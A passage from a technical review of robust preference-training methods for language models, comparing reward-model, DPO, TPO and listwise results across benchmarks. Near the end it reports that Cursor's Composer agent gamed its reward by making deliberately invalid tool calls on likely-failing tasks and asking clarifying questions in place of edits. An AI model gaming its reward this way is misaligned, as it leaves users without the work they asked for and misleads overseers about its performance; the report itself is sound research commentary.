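| 0.4 | 0.46 | 61.0% | 74.7% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 46.4% | 73.4% | 66.4% |

The five-run average rises by 0.6 points at a radius of 0.2, falls by eleven points at 0.4, and at 1.0 is below the 50% expected from guessing. Retraining alone can produce a difference of about 0.6 points. Mandal and colleagues trained two ordinary reward models on Unified-Feedback without its Anthropic comparisons, one for each of two sets of tests, and these scored 73.6% and 73.0%. Averaging five runs should cut such noise by more than half, so the gain could be real. However, 0.2 was the best of several radii, and they identified it from the same RewardBench scores that show the gain. The best of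 several noisy scores tends to be inflated by chance, so the gain would probably shrink on a new benchmark.

Selecting a radius this way can be misleading, as the single runs show. In the earlier version of the paper, a radius of 0.4 performed best, with a gain of nearly three points. In the repeated runs, the same radius led to an average loss of eleven points. Unless other settings also changed, some of those runs must have gone far worse than the first. A large radius is therefore risky partly because training can be unstable, which one successful run can hide.

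On Mistral, robust training gave lower accuracy than ordinary training at all six radii tested; at a radius of 0.1, it was 77.6%. These results show no evidence of a gain, though they have no error bars.

#### The gain in reasoning

Most of the improvement on Gemma comes from Reasoning, where the five-run mean rose from 66.8% to 71.4% at a radius of 0.2. The Chat-Hard mean fell from 45.0% to 42.5%. Since RewardBench weights the four categories equally, the combined score for Chat and Safety must have changed very little.

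Mandal and colleagues break down the Reasoning category only for single runs. One part is mathematics pairs, and the other six are coding pairs in different programming languages. The mathematics pairs count for about half of the category's score. At a radius of 0.2, accuracy on them rose from 47.7% to 61.7%, while average coding accuracy rose by about one point. At 0.4, mathematics accuracy reached 71.1% and coding accuracy fell slightly. The results at 0.4 are the most striking in the paper, but the repeated runs failed to match the run that produced them.

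Higher accuracy on the mathematics pairs may not mean that a model reasons better. In the chi-squared experiments, one reward model's average coding accuracy fell from 85% to 22%, far below chance, yet its mathematics accuracy rose from 57.0% to 64.7%. In the Mistral model trained at a total variation radius of 1.0, coding accuracy similarly fell from 92% to 55% while mathematics accuracy rose from 51.0% to 64.7%. A plausible explanation is that the mathematics pairs share some superficial feature, such as a difference in length or wording between the two solutions. Training that changes the model's response to this feature would then change accuracy on many of the pairs at once. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why robust training should improve reasoning.

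#### Tests closer to the intended shift

Two further tests use HHH Alignment, which contains comparisons on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains multi-turn conversations. With the full training set, the Gemma reward models showed no consistent trend on either. On HHH Alignment, ordinary training scored 83.3% and robust training scored between 81.0% and 83.8% across the six radii. On MT-Bench, ordinary training scored 72.7% and robust training scored between 71.9% and 73.6%.

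Unified-Feedback includes Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, which cover similar ground to HHH Alignment. When Mandal and colleagues removed them, the ordinary model's HHH accuracy fell from 83.3% to 78.2%. Because this shift does measurable harm, it is a better test of robust training. The best robust models reached 80.6%, recovering nearly half of the loss. But a second ordinary model trained without these comparisons reached 79.6%, so at most one point of that recovery exceeds the difference between two ordinary runs. Robust training did not help on MT-Bench when they removed a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. The ordinary model scored 73.1% and the best robust one 72.9%.

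The chi-squared version behaved similarly as the radius grew. Without the Anthropic comparisons, average RewardBench accuracy was 73.0% with ordinary training and 74.5% at a radius of 0.4 (0.2 in the halved units that Mandal and colleagues use). It then fell to 67.5% at 0.6 and 56.5% at 0.8. For both distances, accuracy starts to drop steeply just beyond the radii that look best.

### Results for policies

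The policy experiments measure how well a trained policy ranks existing responses. On RewardBench, for example, a pair of responses counts as correct if the policy gives the preferred one the higher probability. This test is limited because nobody rated the responses the policy wrote itself. It can also favour short responses, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

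The next table shows accuracy for Gemma-2B. "Held-out" means unseen comparisons from Unified-Feedback, while the other two datasets represent a shift.

| Radius | PPO: held-out | PPO: HHH | PPO: MT-Bench | DPO: held-out | DPO: HHH | DPO: MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.3% | 66.2% | 59.8% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 59.4% | 68.1% | 64.7% | 61.3% | 69.0% | 62.1% |
| 0.2 | 59.8% | 67.1% | 59.8% | 61.7% | 69.0% | 62.6% |
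| 0.4 | 60.3% | 68.1% | 60.4% | 61.5% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| 0.6 | 61.1% | 69.0% | 59.8% | 63.3% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| 0.8 | 61.4% | 68.5% | 61.0% | 65.6% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| 1.0 | 59.8% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 65.1% | 56.5% | 64.7% |

The PPO gains are small. HHH scores move in steps of just under half a point, which implies that the test has a little over 200 pairs. PPO's best gain of 2.8 points is therefore six pairs, and the sampling error for a score near 66% on a test of that size is about three points. PPO's largest gain on MT-Bench occurs at 0.1 and disappears at 0.2, which suggests noise. Training was also very short, using 5,000 prompts and taking about ten minutes on eight processors.

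On RewardBench, robust PPO at a radius of 0.1 raised average accuracy from 48.7% to 52.3%, and Reasoning rose by ten points. The improvement again came from the mathematics pairs, where accuracy rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, while accuracy fell in all six programming languages. Guessing would score 50% on the mathematics pairs, so a policy that scores 14% is detecting a real difference between the responses but using it to rank them the wrong way round. At 38% it does so less often, but is still worse than chance.

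For Mistral, the ordinary PPO policy scored below chance on held-out data (36.8%), HHH (42.1%) and MT-Bench (31.3%). The best robust policies scored 49.6%, 57.4% and 57.8%. These large gains probably reflect a failed baseline run more than protection against shift, because the robust policies never got above chance even on held-out data. In *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, Sahu and Wells (2025) raise a related objection to building robust methods on PPO, that its stability depends heavily on the details of components such as the value network.

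DPO gives the best evidence for the method. Gemma's MT-Bench accuracy rises steadily from 61.2% to 68.2% as the radius increases from 0 to 0.8. On Mistral, a radius of 0.4 raises HHH accuracy from 75.5% to 80.6% and MT-Bench accuracy from 67.7% to 72.1%, and every radius from 0.1 to 0.8 improves both. However, the best radius is much larger than for the reward models, and it can be close to one that lowers accuracy. Gemma's HHH accuracy drops by over 14 points when the radius increases from 0.8 to 1.0.

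Robust DPO also improves accuracy on held-out data from the training distribution, from 60.9% to 65.6% for Gemma and from 69.5% to 72.2% for Mistral. The robust objective trades a higher average loss on the training distribution for a lower worst-case loss, so accuracy there would normally stay level or fall slightly instead of improving.

Ordinary DPO may have been undertrained, since it made only one pass through the data, whereas Gemma's reward model made two and ranked 76.5% of the same kind of pairs correctly. Robust DPO may have made its single pass more effective by giving more weight to pairs that the policy still got wrong. As expected of robust training, the reward models' held-out accuracy does fall, to 75.4% at a radius of 1.0. Comparing robust DPO with ordinary DPO trained for longer or with a higher learning rate could test this explanation. Robust DPO may still show some protection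 against shift in that comparison, since at a radius of 0.4 Mistral gained more than twice as much on HHH and MT-Bench as on held-out data.

### Reweighting parts of a response

A wrong answer can contain mostly correct steps. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a person eats two yogurts a day, and yogurts are on sale at four for \$5. Asked for the cost over 30 days, one of their models correctly works out that 60 yogurts make 15 packs, then answers \$15 without multiplying by the price of a pack. Giving the whole response more weight would add weight to the correct steps as well as the wrong one. Their method, Distributionally Robust Token Optimization (DRTO), divides each response into spans and weights each span separately.

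The program looks for tokens that had a probability below 5% when the policy generated them. The response could often have continued differently at such a token. The program may start a new span there, but each span must have at least 16 tokens and each response at most eight spans. For example, if a 120-token response has unlikely tokens at positions 10, 45, 52 and 90, the program can start new spans at 45 and 90. A cut at 10 would make the first span too short, and a cut at 52 would make the span that starts at 45 only seven tokens long.

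Each span's loss is the average PPO loss over its tokens. It tends to be high where the advantage is negative, meaning the response turned out worse than the value network predicted. All responses start with equal weight, divided among their spans, so a response with more spans does not count for more. The program then computes the worst case over all the spans in a batch of 256 responses.

The KL version uses a radius of 0.01. The chi-squared version uses a radius of 0.1, which gives about a third more weight to a span whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean.

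DRTO builds on Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which adds a per-token reward to ordinary PPO. This reward is higher when a DPO-trained model gives the token more probability than the reference model does, so the policy gets feedback throughout the response as well as at its end. Jin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 mathematics prompts and a Qwen model of the same size on coding prompts. The chi-squared version of DRTO scored 4.4 points higher than RTO on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, and the KL version scored 2.7 points higher on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark. Training took 16 to 17% longer.

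The 4.4-point gain on MATH-500 amounts to 22 more problems solved, and the training runs used a single random seed. If the two models' errors were independent, sampling error on the difference could be as much as three points, not counting variation between runs. The coding gain looks less useful compared with other methods. Supervised fine-tuning on example solutions matched the KL version's LiveCodeBench score, and DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method without a robust objective, exceeded it. The KL version also lost accuracy on HumanEval, another coding benchmark.

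#### How much of the gain comes from robustness

DRTO and RTO differ in more than the weighting. Jin and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.005 for DRTO and 0.01 for RTO, which lets the DRTO policy move further from the reference model. They also collected 512 responses at a time for DRTO and 256 for RTO. Either difference could change accuracy without any reweighting.

An earlier version of the paper, from April 2026, gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Its method reweighted whole responses instead of spans, and it reported accuracy at several radii. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and GSM-Plus contains versions of them with changed numbers or distracting details.

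| Version and benchmark | RTO (no reweighting) | Radius 0.001 | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared, GSM8K | 73.2% | 78.5% | 78.6% | 79.9% | 79.5% |
| Chi-squared, GSM-Plus | 53.0% | 57.1% | 57.0% | 57.2% | 56.7% |
| KL, GSM8K | 73.2% | 78.4% | 78.5% | 78.4% | 78.3% |
| KL, GSM-Plus | 53.0% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 56.4% | 55.8% |

At a chi-squared radius of 0.001, a response whose loss is one standard deviation above the mean gets about 3% more weight than an average one. The objective is then almost the same as RTO's, yet accuracy on GSM8K is 5.3 points higher than with RTO. Raising the radius a hundredfold adds another 1.4 points. If the reweighting caused the gain, most of the gain should disappear as the radius approaches zero.

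Adding the same reweighting to ordinary PPO had little effect, raising GSM8K accuracy from 73.2% to 73.8%. Jin and colleagues conclude that robust training works well only with the token-level rewards. That would explain the PPO result, but not why a nearly zero radius works almost as well as a larger one.

One result does fit their account. When they trained on GSM8K's own training problems, RTO scored 80.2% and the two robust versions scored 80.1% and 79.8%. The robust versions therefore had an advantage only when training and test problems came from different sources. A weaker KL penalty might produce the same pattern if it helped mainly on unfamiliar problems. Running DRTO's code with its settings unchanged except for a radius of zero would distinguish between the two explanations.

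## Robust training against shifts in preferences

At NeurIPS 2025, Xu and colleagues presented two versions of DPO designed for preference shift. Wasserstein DPO trains against small changes to the comparisons. KL DPO trains against changes in how common each comparison is by giving more weight to high-loss comparisons.

### Wasserstein DPO and KL DPO

Finding the worst distribution in a Wasserstein set would mean searching over altered texts at every training step. Wasserstein DPO replaces the search with a penalty:

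$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi_\theta) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|\nabla_z\,\ell_\theta(z_i)\big\|^2}.$$

The gradient $\nabla_z\ell_\theta$ is taken with respect to the comparison, so its length measures how fast the loss can rise as the comparison changes. If comparison $i$ moves a short distance $d_i$, its loss rises by at most about $d_i$ times that length. When the Wasserstein distance of order two is limited to a radius $\rho$, the $d_i^2$ average at most $\rho^2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average loss rises by at most about $\rho$ times the root mean square of the gradient lengths. For two comparisons with gradient lengths of 1 and 3, the root mean square is about 2.24, so a radius of 0.01 adds at most about 0.022 to the average loss.

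Words cannot change by small amounts, so Xu and colleagues take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent it. The penalty therefore makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in the embeddings. It does not cover changes to the label, which also cannot change by small amounts. This is odd for a method aimed at preference shift, in which the same two responses get the opposite label. The penalty can help only indirectly, by discouraging the policy from relying on fine details of the text.

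Each processor handles only a few comparisons at a time, which makes the root mean square noisy. In practice, Xu and colleagues therefore penalise each comparison's squared gradient length. They justify this as an upper bound on the original penalty, but the bound fails when the root mean square is between zero and one, because squaring then makes it smaller. In the example, the squared version adds 0.05 instead of 0.022. With gradient lengths of 0.1 and 0.3, it would add 0.0005 instead of 0.0022.

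Another limitation of the penalty form is that the theorem behind it assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. The neglected terms are then of order $1/n$, much smaller than the penalty. Such a radius allows for sampling error but not for a change in users. The theorem does not show that the penalty approximates the worst case for a fixed radius large enough to cover new users.

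KL DPO uses the exponential weights of a KL ambiguity set, $q_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$, with a fixed temperature in place of a fixed radius. The program gathers the losses from all processors before computing the weights, because weights based on a few comparisons would be very noisy. Xu and colleagues used temperatures between 0.005 and 0.1 for their Llama models. At 0.005, a comparison whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's gets about 55 times its weight. However, the losses stay close together in those experiments, because $\beta = 0.01$ shrinks every gap in implicit reward.

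Xu and colleagues prove that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in fixed features up to a normalising constant, the parameters fitted by both methods converge to those that unlimited data would give. Their bound on the error falls as $n^{-1/4}$ for $n$ comparisons, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many comparisons instead of four times as many. The slower rate may come from the proof technique, and they leave open whether a better one is possible. The KL bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially as the temperature falls, which makes it uninformative at a temperature like 0.005. Neither bound concerns how well the policy serves people with different preferences.

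### Experiments with simulated preferences

Xu and colleagues simulate a preference shift by changing how they combine the scores of a reward model. In the smallest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 to continue short texts. A classifier scored each continuation for fear and anger, and the training preferences put nine-tenths of the weight on fear. They moved the weight in the test score towards anger. DPO did best when the test score matched the training preferences and got worse as the weight on anger increased. Both robust versions of DPO stayed stable over the whole range and beat standard DPO once the weights had shifted.

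The next experiment used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores a response on 19 qualities. Xu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on preferences that combined two qualities equally, and repeated this for three pairs of qualities. They tested every model on the same five scores: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and an overall score. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five in every case. One of the training pairs was correctness and helpfulness, so in that run the robust versions beat DPO even on the qualities they were trained on. At least part of the gain therefore appears without any shift, as in Mandal and colleagues' DPO experiments. The test is also fairly mild, because a correct and coherent answer will usually be helpful too.

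#### The leaderboard results

For the largest experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and paired the one ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They tested the trained models on a public set of six benchmarks. KL DPO raised the eight-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 62% to as much as 75% on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and from 3% to as much as 24% on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about short stories, accuracy fell from 44% to 34% or 36%, depending on the temperature. Almost all of the fall was on questions about where objects are and how to allocate people to teams. Xu and colleagues did not run Wasserstein DPO at this size because it needs two gradient calculations per step.

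A score of 3% on MATH is suspiciously low for this model. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) fine-tuned the same three Llama models with ordinary DPO, also using preferences from ArmoRM. The training data and settings differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Model and benchmark | DPO, Xu and colleagues | KL DPO, Xu and colleagues | DPO, Jian and Yang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, IFEval | 48% | 53–56% | 51.3% |
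| 1B, MATH | 8% | 8% | 8.1% |
| 3B, IFEval | 55% | 74% | 61.5% |
| 3B, MATH | 8% | 19% | 21.4% |
| 8B, IFEval | 62% | 72–75% | 75.4% |
| 8B, MATH | 3% | 22–24% | 19.5% |
| 8B, MuSR | 44% | 34–36% | 38.0% |

At eight billion parameters, Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO does about as well as KL DPO on all three benchmarks, so most of the gain that Xu and colleagues report there probably reflects their weak baseline. That baseline's IFEval accuracy fell from 62% to 53% between the second and fourth passes through the data. Meta had already preference-trained the Llama models, and further DPO may have caused forgetting, the loss of behaviour learned earlier. KL DPO seems to have prevented much of this, which is useful but not the same as serving people with new preferences. At three billion parameters, KL DPO scores well above both versions of DPO on IFEval, and this is the clearest result that a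 weak baseline does not explain.

A reward model supplied the training preferences in all of these experiments, and it also scored the results in the emotion and ArmoRM experiments. No person judged any of the responses. Real groups of users can differ in ways that no mixture of the reward model's scores captures. The leaderboard benchmarks have correct answers, so they do not measure preferences.

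### Protecting known groups

Earlier methods divided the preference data by group. In group robust preference optimisation, which Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, developers keep a separate set of comparisons for each group and minimise the DPO loss under the worst weighting of the groups. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced the same year, fits a reward model for each subpopulation. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the method uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which subpopulation each comparison came from and refitting that subpopulation's reward model. It then trains one policy to maximise the lowest of the models' rewards.

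Group labels make it possible to protect a minority whose preferences would be outweighed in an average. Suppose that office workers supply 60% of the comparisons on a prompt and choose the thorough response 90% of the time, while drivers supply 40% and choose the short one 90% of the time. Overall, the thorough response wins 58% of the comparisons, and ordinary DPO fits that rate. The average loss is then 0.58 for office workers and 0.84 for drivers. Group-robust training lowers the model's preference for the thorough response to 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.69. The drivers' loss falls, the office workers' loss rises, and the average over all comparisons rises slightly, from 0.68 to 0.69.

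When groups prefer different responses to a single prompt, minimising the worst group's loss leaves the model favouring neither response, regardless of how large the groups are or how strongly they feel. Every group's loss is then $\log 2$, and favouring either response would raise the loss of the group that prefers the other. A group with 1% of the comparisons can therefore cancel the preference of the other 99%. Developers can limit this effect by keeping the group weights within some distance of their training proportions. If the prompt reveals who is asking, the policy can also learn a different answer for each group, so no group has to give up its preferred response.

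Deciding which group is worst off raises two further problems. A group whose raters choose at random has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model does, so robust training keeps giving it weight even though there is nothing to learn from it. MaxMin-RLHF compares rewards instead of losses, but Bradley–Terry fixes only the differences between rewards, so an arbitrary offset can determine which group has the lowest reward. The method therefore needs a common zero point, which the preference comparisons do not provide.

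### Separate radii for groups, prompts and labels

TPO, Jian and Yang's method, gives each kind of shift its own ambiguity set. Across groups, it lets the mixture move by a limited total variation distance from the training proportions. Within a group, it moves the embedding of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss most, while keeping the responses fixed. It also lets a share $\rho$ of the labels on each comparison reverse. With $m$ for the implicit reward gap in favour of the response the rater chose, the worst-case loss for the labels has a simple form:

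$$\ell(m) + \rho\,\max(m, 0).$$

Reversing a label changes the logistic loss from $\ell(m)$ to $\ell(-m)$, an increase of exactly $m$, where $m$ is the gap by which the model favours the rater's choice. If the model already ranks the pair against the rater, a reversal would lower the loss, so the worst case leaves the label as it is. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss on a comparison by widening the gap. When each label may be reversed with probability up to $\rho$, the worst-case loss is lowest at a gap of $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, where the model gives the rater's choice a probability of $1-\rho$. At $\rho = 0.05$, the target gap is 2.9. This loss covers preference shift more directly than a gradient penalty on the text, but it allows for the same amount of disagreement on every comparison in a group, so it cannot account for new users who differ about length but agree about accuracy.

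Jian and Yang tested TPO on the emotion data with several simulated shifts. Their groups were six clusters of similar texts rather than groups of people. The table shows how often a half-billion-parameter Qwen model ranked pairs correctly.

| Method | No shift, average | Preference shift, average | Preference shift, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.9% | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.9% | 84.0% | 81.5% |
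| TPO, groups only | 84.9% | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| TPO, prompts only | 85.9% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| TPO, labels only | 85.6% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| TPO, all three | 87.0% | 85.4% | 82.3% |

Allowing for reversed labels is the part of TPO designed for preference shift, but perturbing the prompts helped more under that shift. The prompt perturbations may work mainly as general regularisation. The groups-only version, which includes Ramesh and colleagues' method as a special case, should handle changes in the mixture of groups best. When Jian and Yang changed that mixture, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 76.2% to 76.8%, and on a one-billion-parameter Llama model it brought no improvement.

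The Llama results also count against Wasserstein DPO. Under preference shift it averaged 85.3%, compared with 86.9% for ordinary DPO, and its worst-group accuracy was also lower. Jian and Yang were promoting a competing method and may have tuned it more carefully. But if the benefit of Wasserstein DPO disappears when the model changes, developers cannot count on it without testing it themselves.

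### Uncertain rewards and preference probabilities

A robust objective can also allow for errors in the reward model's scores. The usual version maximises the lowest reward the policy could receive if the scores were wrong by a limited amount. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too pessimistic. They instead minimise the largest regret, where regret is the difference between the policy's reward and the reward of the best policy under the same corrected scores.

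Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1 and response B a score of 0.8, and the errors in the two scores can add up to at most $\delta$. To lower the policy's reward, the worst case subtracts $\delta$ from the response the policy uses most. For any $\delta$ above 0.2, the best defence is to use both equally often, which ignores the fact that A scored higher. To raise regret, the worst case adds $\delta$ to a response the policy neglects. The best defence is then to produce A with probability

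$$\pi_A = \frac12 + \frac{0.1}{\delta}.$$

The policy produces A 60% of the time at $\delta = 1$ and 75% of the time at $\delta = 0.4$. It approaches an even split only as the possible error becomes very large. A real language model has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm estimates the worst case from sampled ones. In effect, it adds a bonus for responses that score well but have a low probability.

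Wang and colleagues tested whether this prevents overoptimisation, using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people. Gold reward peaked at 1.43 with regret optimisation, 1.27 with group relative policy optimisation (the method it modifies), 1.20 with PPO and 0.79 with the usual robust objective. Developers would reach these peaks only if they knew when to stop training. The experiment tested errors in a reward model, not a change of users. The formulation could cover such a change, but it averages reward over the population, so a minority's preferences still count only in proportion to its size.

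Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, replace the reward function with the probability that people prefer one response to another. They train a policy to maximise its win rate against the strongest competing policy, under the least favourable preference probabilities within a given KL distance, or radius, of the estimates. A radius of 0.02 can turn a 60–40 preference into an even split, while a 90–10 preference needs 0.51. A moderate radius therefore discounts slim majorities and leaves strong ones mostly intact. The allowed probabilities can also include majorities for responses that no rater chose, which reweighting recorded comparisons cannot produce. In a summarisation task, language models acting as judges preferred the robust policy to its non-robust counterpart in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues present their experiments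 as illustrations of the method, not as verification of its guarantees.

### Mislabelled comparisons

The main objection to worst-case weighting is that it gives mislabelled comparisons more weight, as in the earlier four-comparison example. When the model ranks a pair correctly, a wrong label raises the loss on that pair by the full implicit reward gap $m$, so KL DPO multiplies the pair's weight by $e^{m/\tau}$. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and a gap of 2, the mislabelled pair gets 7.4 times the weight it would have had with the correct label. This factor grows as the model becomes more confident in the correct ranking.

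How much damage this does depends on where the mistakes fall. Suppose that 10% of the labels on a set of similar pairs are wrong. Ordinary DPO settles at a gap of $\log 9$, about 2.2, which matches the 90% of labels that are right. KL DPO settles where the weighted pulls of the right and wrong labels balance:

$$0.9\,\sigma(-m) = 0.1\,e^{m/\tau}\,\sigma(m), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = \frac{\tau}{1+\tau}\,\log 9.$$

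The gap shrinks from 1.1 at a temperature of 1 to 0.20 at 0.1 and 0.011 at 0.005, but it never changes sign. Mistakes spread evenly over similar pairs therefore weaken what the model learns without reversing it. Mistakes that share a recognisable feature are more dangerous, because the model can lower its worst-case loss by learning them.

This calculation may also explain the leaderboard results. At $\beta = 0.01$, an implicit reward gap of 2.2 means that the two responses differ by 220 in their log-probability ratio between policy and reference model. A gap of 0.011 corresponds to a difference of only 1.1. If the training pairs conflict even slightly, KL DPO stops moving away from the reference model long before ordinary DPO would, so it preserves more of the original model's abilities. In that case, ordinary DPO with a larger $\beta$ or fewer steps might do as well. Xu and colleagues compared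 different amounts of DPO training on the one-billion-parameter model, where IFEval accuracy stayed at 48%, but they kept $\beta$ the same.

A method designed for noisy labels needs the opposite weighting, giving less influence to comparisons with high loss. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which changes DPO by one line of code, and reports better responses with and without added noise. Dr. DPO is meant to limit the effect of bad data, so its weights probably fall as the loss rises, even though it uses the language of distributionally robust optimisation. Jian and Yang's test results are consistent with this. When they reversed the training labels on the pairs with the widest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well as long as few labels were affected. Under preference shift, its worst-group accuracy was lower than ordinary DPO's, by 2.3 points on Qwen and 2.6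 on Llama.

Protecting minority preferences conflicts with limiting the effect of rater mistakes because both can produce a high loss on a pair that most other comparisons would rank the other way. Raising the weight of such comparisons protects the minority but amplifies the mistakes, and lowering it does the reverse. No rule based on the loss alone can distinguish the two. Group labels help because comparisons in the same group share a weight, which a few mistakes barely affect when the group is large.

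#### Tests with corrupted rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this objection directly in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*. They used a dataset with four ranked responses per prompt and corrupted the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and top-rank corruption moves a lower response to first place. They compared each model's ranking with uncorrupted rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse and about 0 for a random order. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The total variation column is their version of Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO.

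| Training rankings | DPO | Total variation DPO | KL DPO | Listwise | Robust listwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.338 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Near-tie, 40% | 0.291 | 0.319 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 |
| Near-tie, 100% | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Top-rank, 40% | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Top-rank, 100% | 0.039 | −0.056 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

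Both robust versions of DPO beat ordinary DPO on clean rankings and under near-tie corruption, but did worse under top-rank corruption. The factor $e^{m/\tau}$ predicts this for KL DPO. Swapping two nearly equal responses creates a mistake with a small gap, which gains little weight, while promoting a poor response creates a mistake with a large gap, which gains much more. The pattern was less clear on a smaller Qwen model, where KL DPO beat ordinary DPO when 40% of the rankings had top-rank corruption. Many of the differences are only 0.02 or 0.03 and could be due to chance. The results therefore give the objection some support when ranking errors are large, but little when the responses are nearly equal.

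The last two columns show methods that learn from the whole ranking. The listwise loss extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the best of four responses, then the best of the remaining three, and so on. The robust version assumes that a share $\rho$ of the probability may belong to a different ranking. The worst ranking is always the one that puts the model's lowest-scoring response first and its highest-scoring one last, so the program can find it by sorting. The loss is then

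$$(1-\rho)\,\ell(\text{observed ranking}) + \rho\,\ell(\text{worst ranking}).$$

With two responses, this is the same as TPO's loss for reversed labels. In both methods, each prompt keeps its share of the training weight, so a wrong label cannot gain influence at the expense of correct ones. The protection slightly reduces performance on clean data, where Kendall's $\tau$ falls from 0.362 to 0.347 at $\rho = 0.05$. It also depends on the radius $\rho$. When top-rank corruption affected every ranking, $\rho = 0.05$ raised the score from 0.103 to 0.146, but $\rho = 0.10$ lowered it to 0.076.

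## Retraining on fresh comparisons

Reweighting old comparisons cannot reveal a preference that no rater expressed. Developers who fine-tune continually get that information by collecting new comparisons, usually in a loop:

1. They sample two responses from the current policy for each prompt in a new batch, or release the policy and record what users do with its responses.
2. Raters or users supply the judgements.
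3. The developers retrain the reward model on the new comparisons, with or without the old ones.
4. They train the policy against the new reward model. With DPO, steps 3 and 4 are a single fit.
5. They test the new policy against the one in use, release it if it is no worse, and start again.

In 2022, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward model and policy about once a week with new human comparisons. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) credit them with the first use of this approach. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference training with a reward model.) The early data contained few high-scoring responses, so Bai and colleagues' reward model was poorly calibrated on them. Better policies produced more of these responses for raters to compare. The team restarted the policy from the supervised fine-tuned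 model in every round.

### Learning from live users

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in language models, has shortened the loop to hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company uses these choices directly as the reward, without a learned reward model. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

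$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the best policy makes a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The training method needs samples from the current policy, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next one. In September 2025 this took one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), and the gain came from withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

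In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Each cycle takes about five hours and includes a set of tests before release. In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are small, and the post gives no error bars.

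The rules that turned user behaviour into reward also had gaps. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to avoid negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because code it did not write could not lower its reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to sustain with real users, who want their work done, than in a simulation. But Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and then changed the reward. Developers who retrain this often therefore need measurements that the reward does not include.

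### Why a fixed reward model goes stale

When developers keep the reward model fixed, the policy often improves at first and then overoptimises, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

For example, suppose that people prefer longer replies up to about 200 words and shorter ones beyond that, but the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount per word. Nearly all the comparisons involve replies of 50 to 150 words, so the best fit adds points for length. The policy then learns to write 400-word replies, which score highly although people dislike them. The training data might include a few long replies, but too few to change the fit. Given enough comparisons, a more flexible reward model could learn from the long replies that the preference reverses.

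Covariate shift is a change in the inputs that leaves the rule linking inputs to labels unchanged. A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters can represent that rule. Ackermann and colleagues argue that overoptimisation is covariate shift under a misspecified model. Their importance weights emphasise old comparisons whose responses have become more probable under the current policy. In the example, the few long replies would gain weight until the reward model penalised length.

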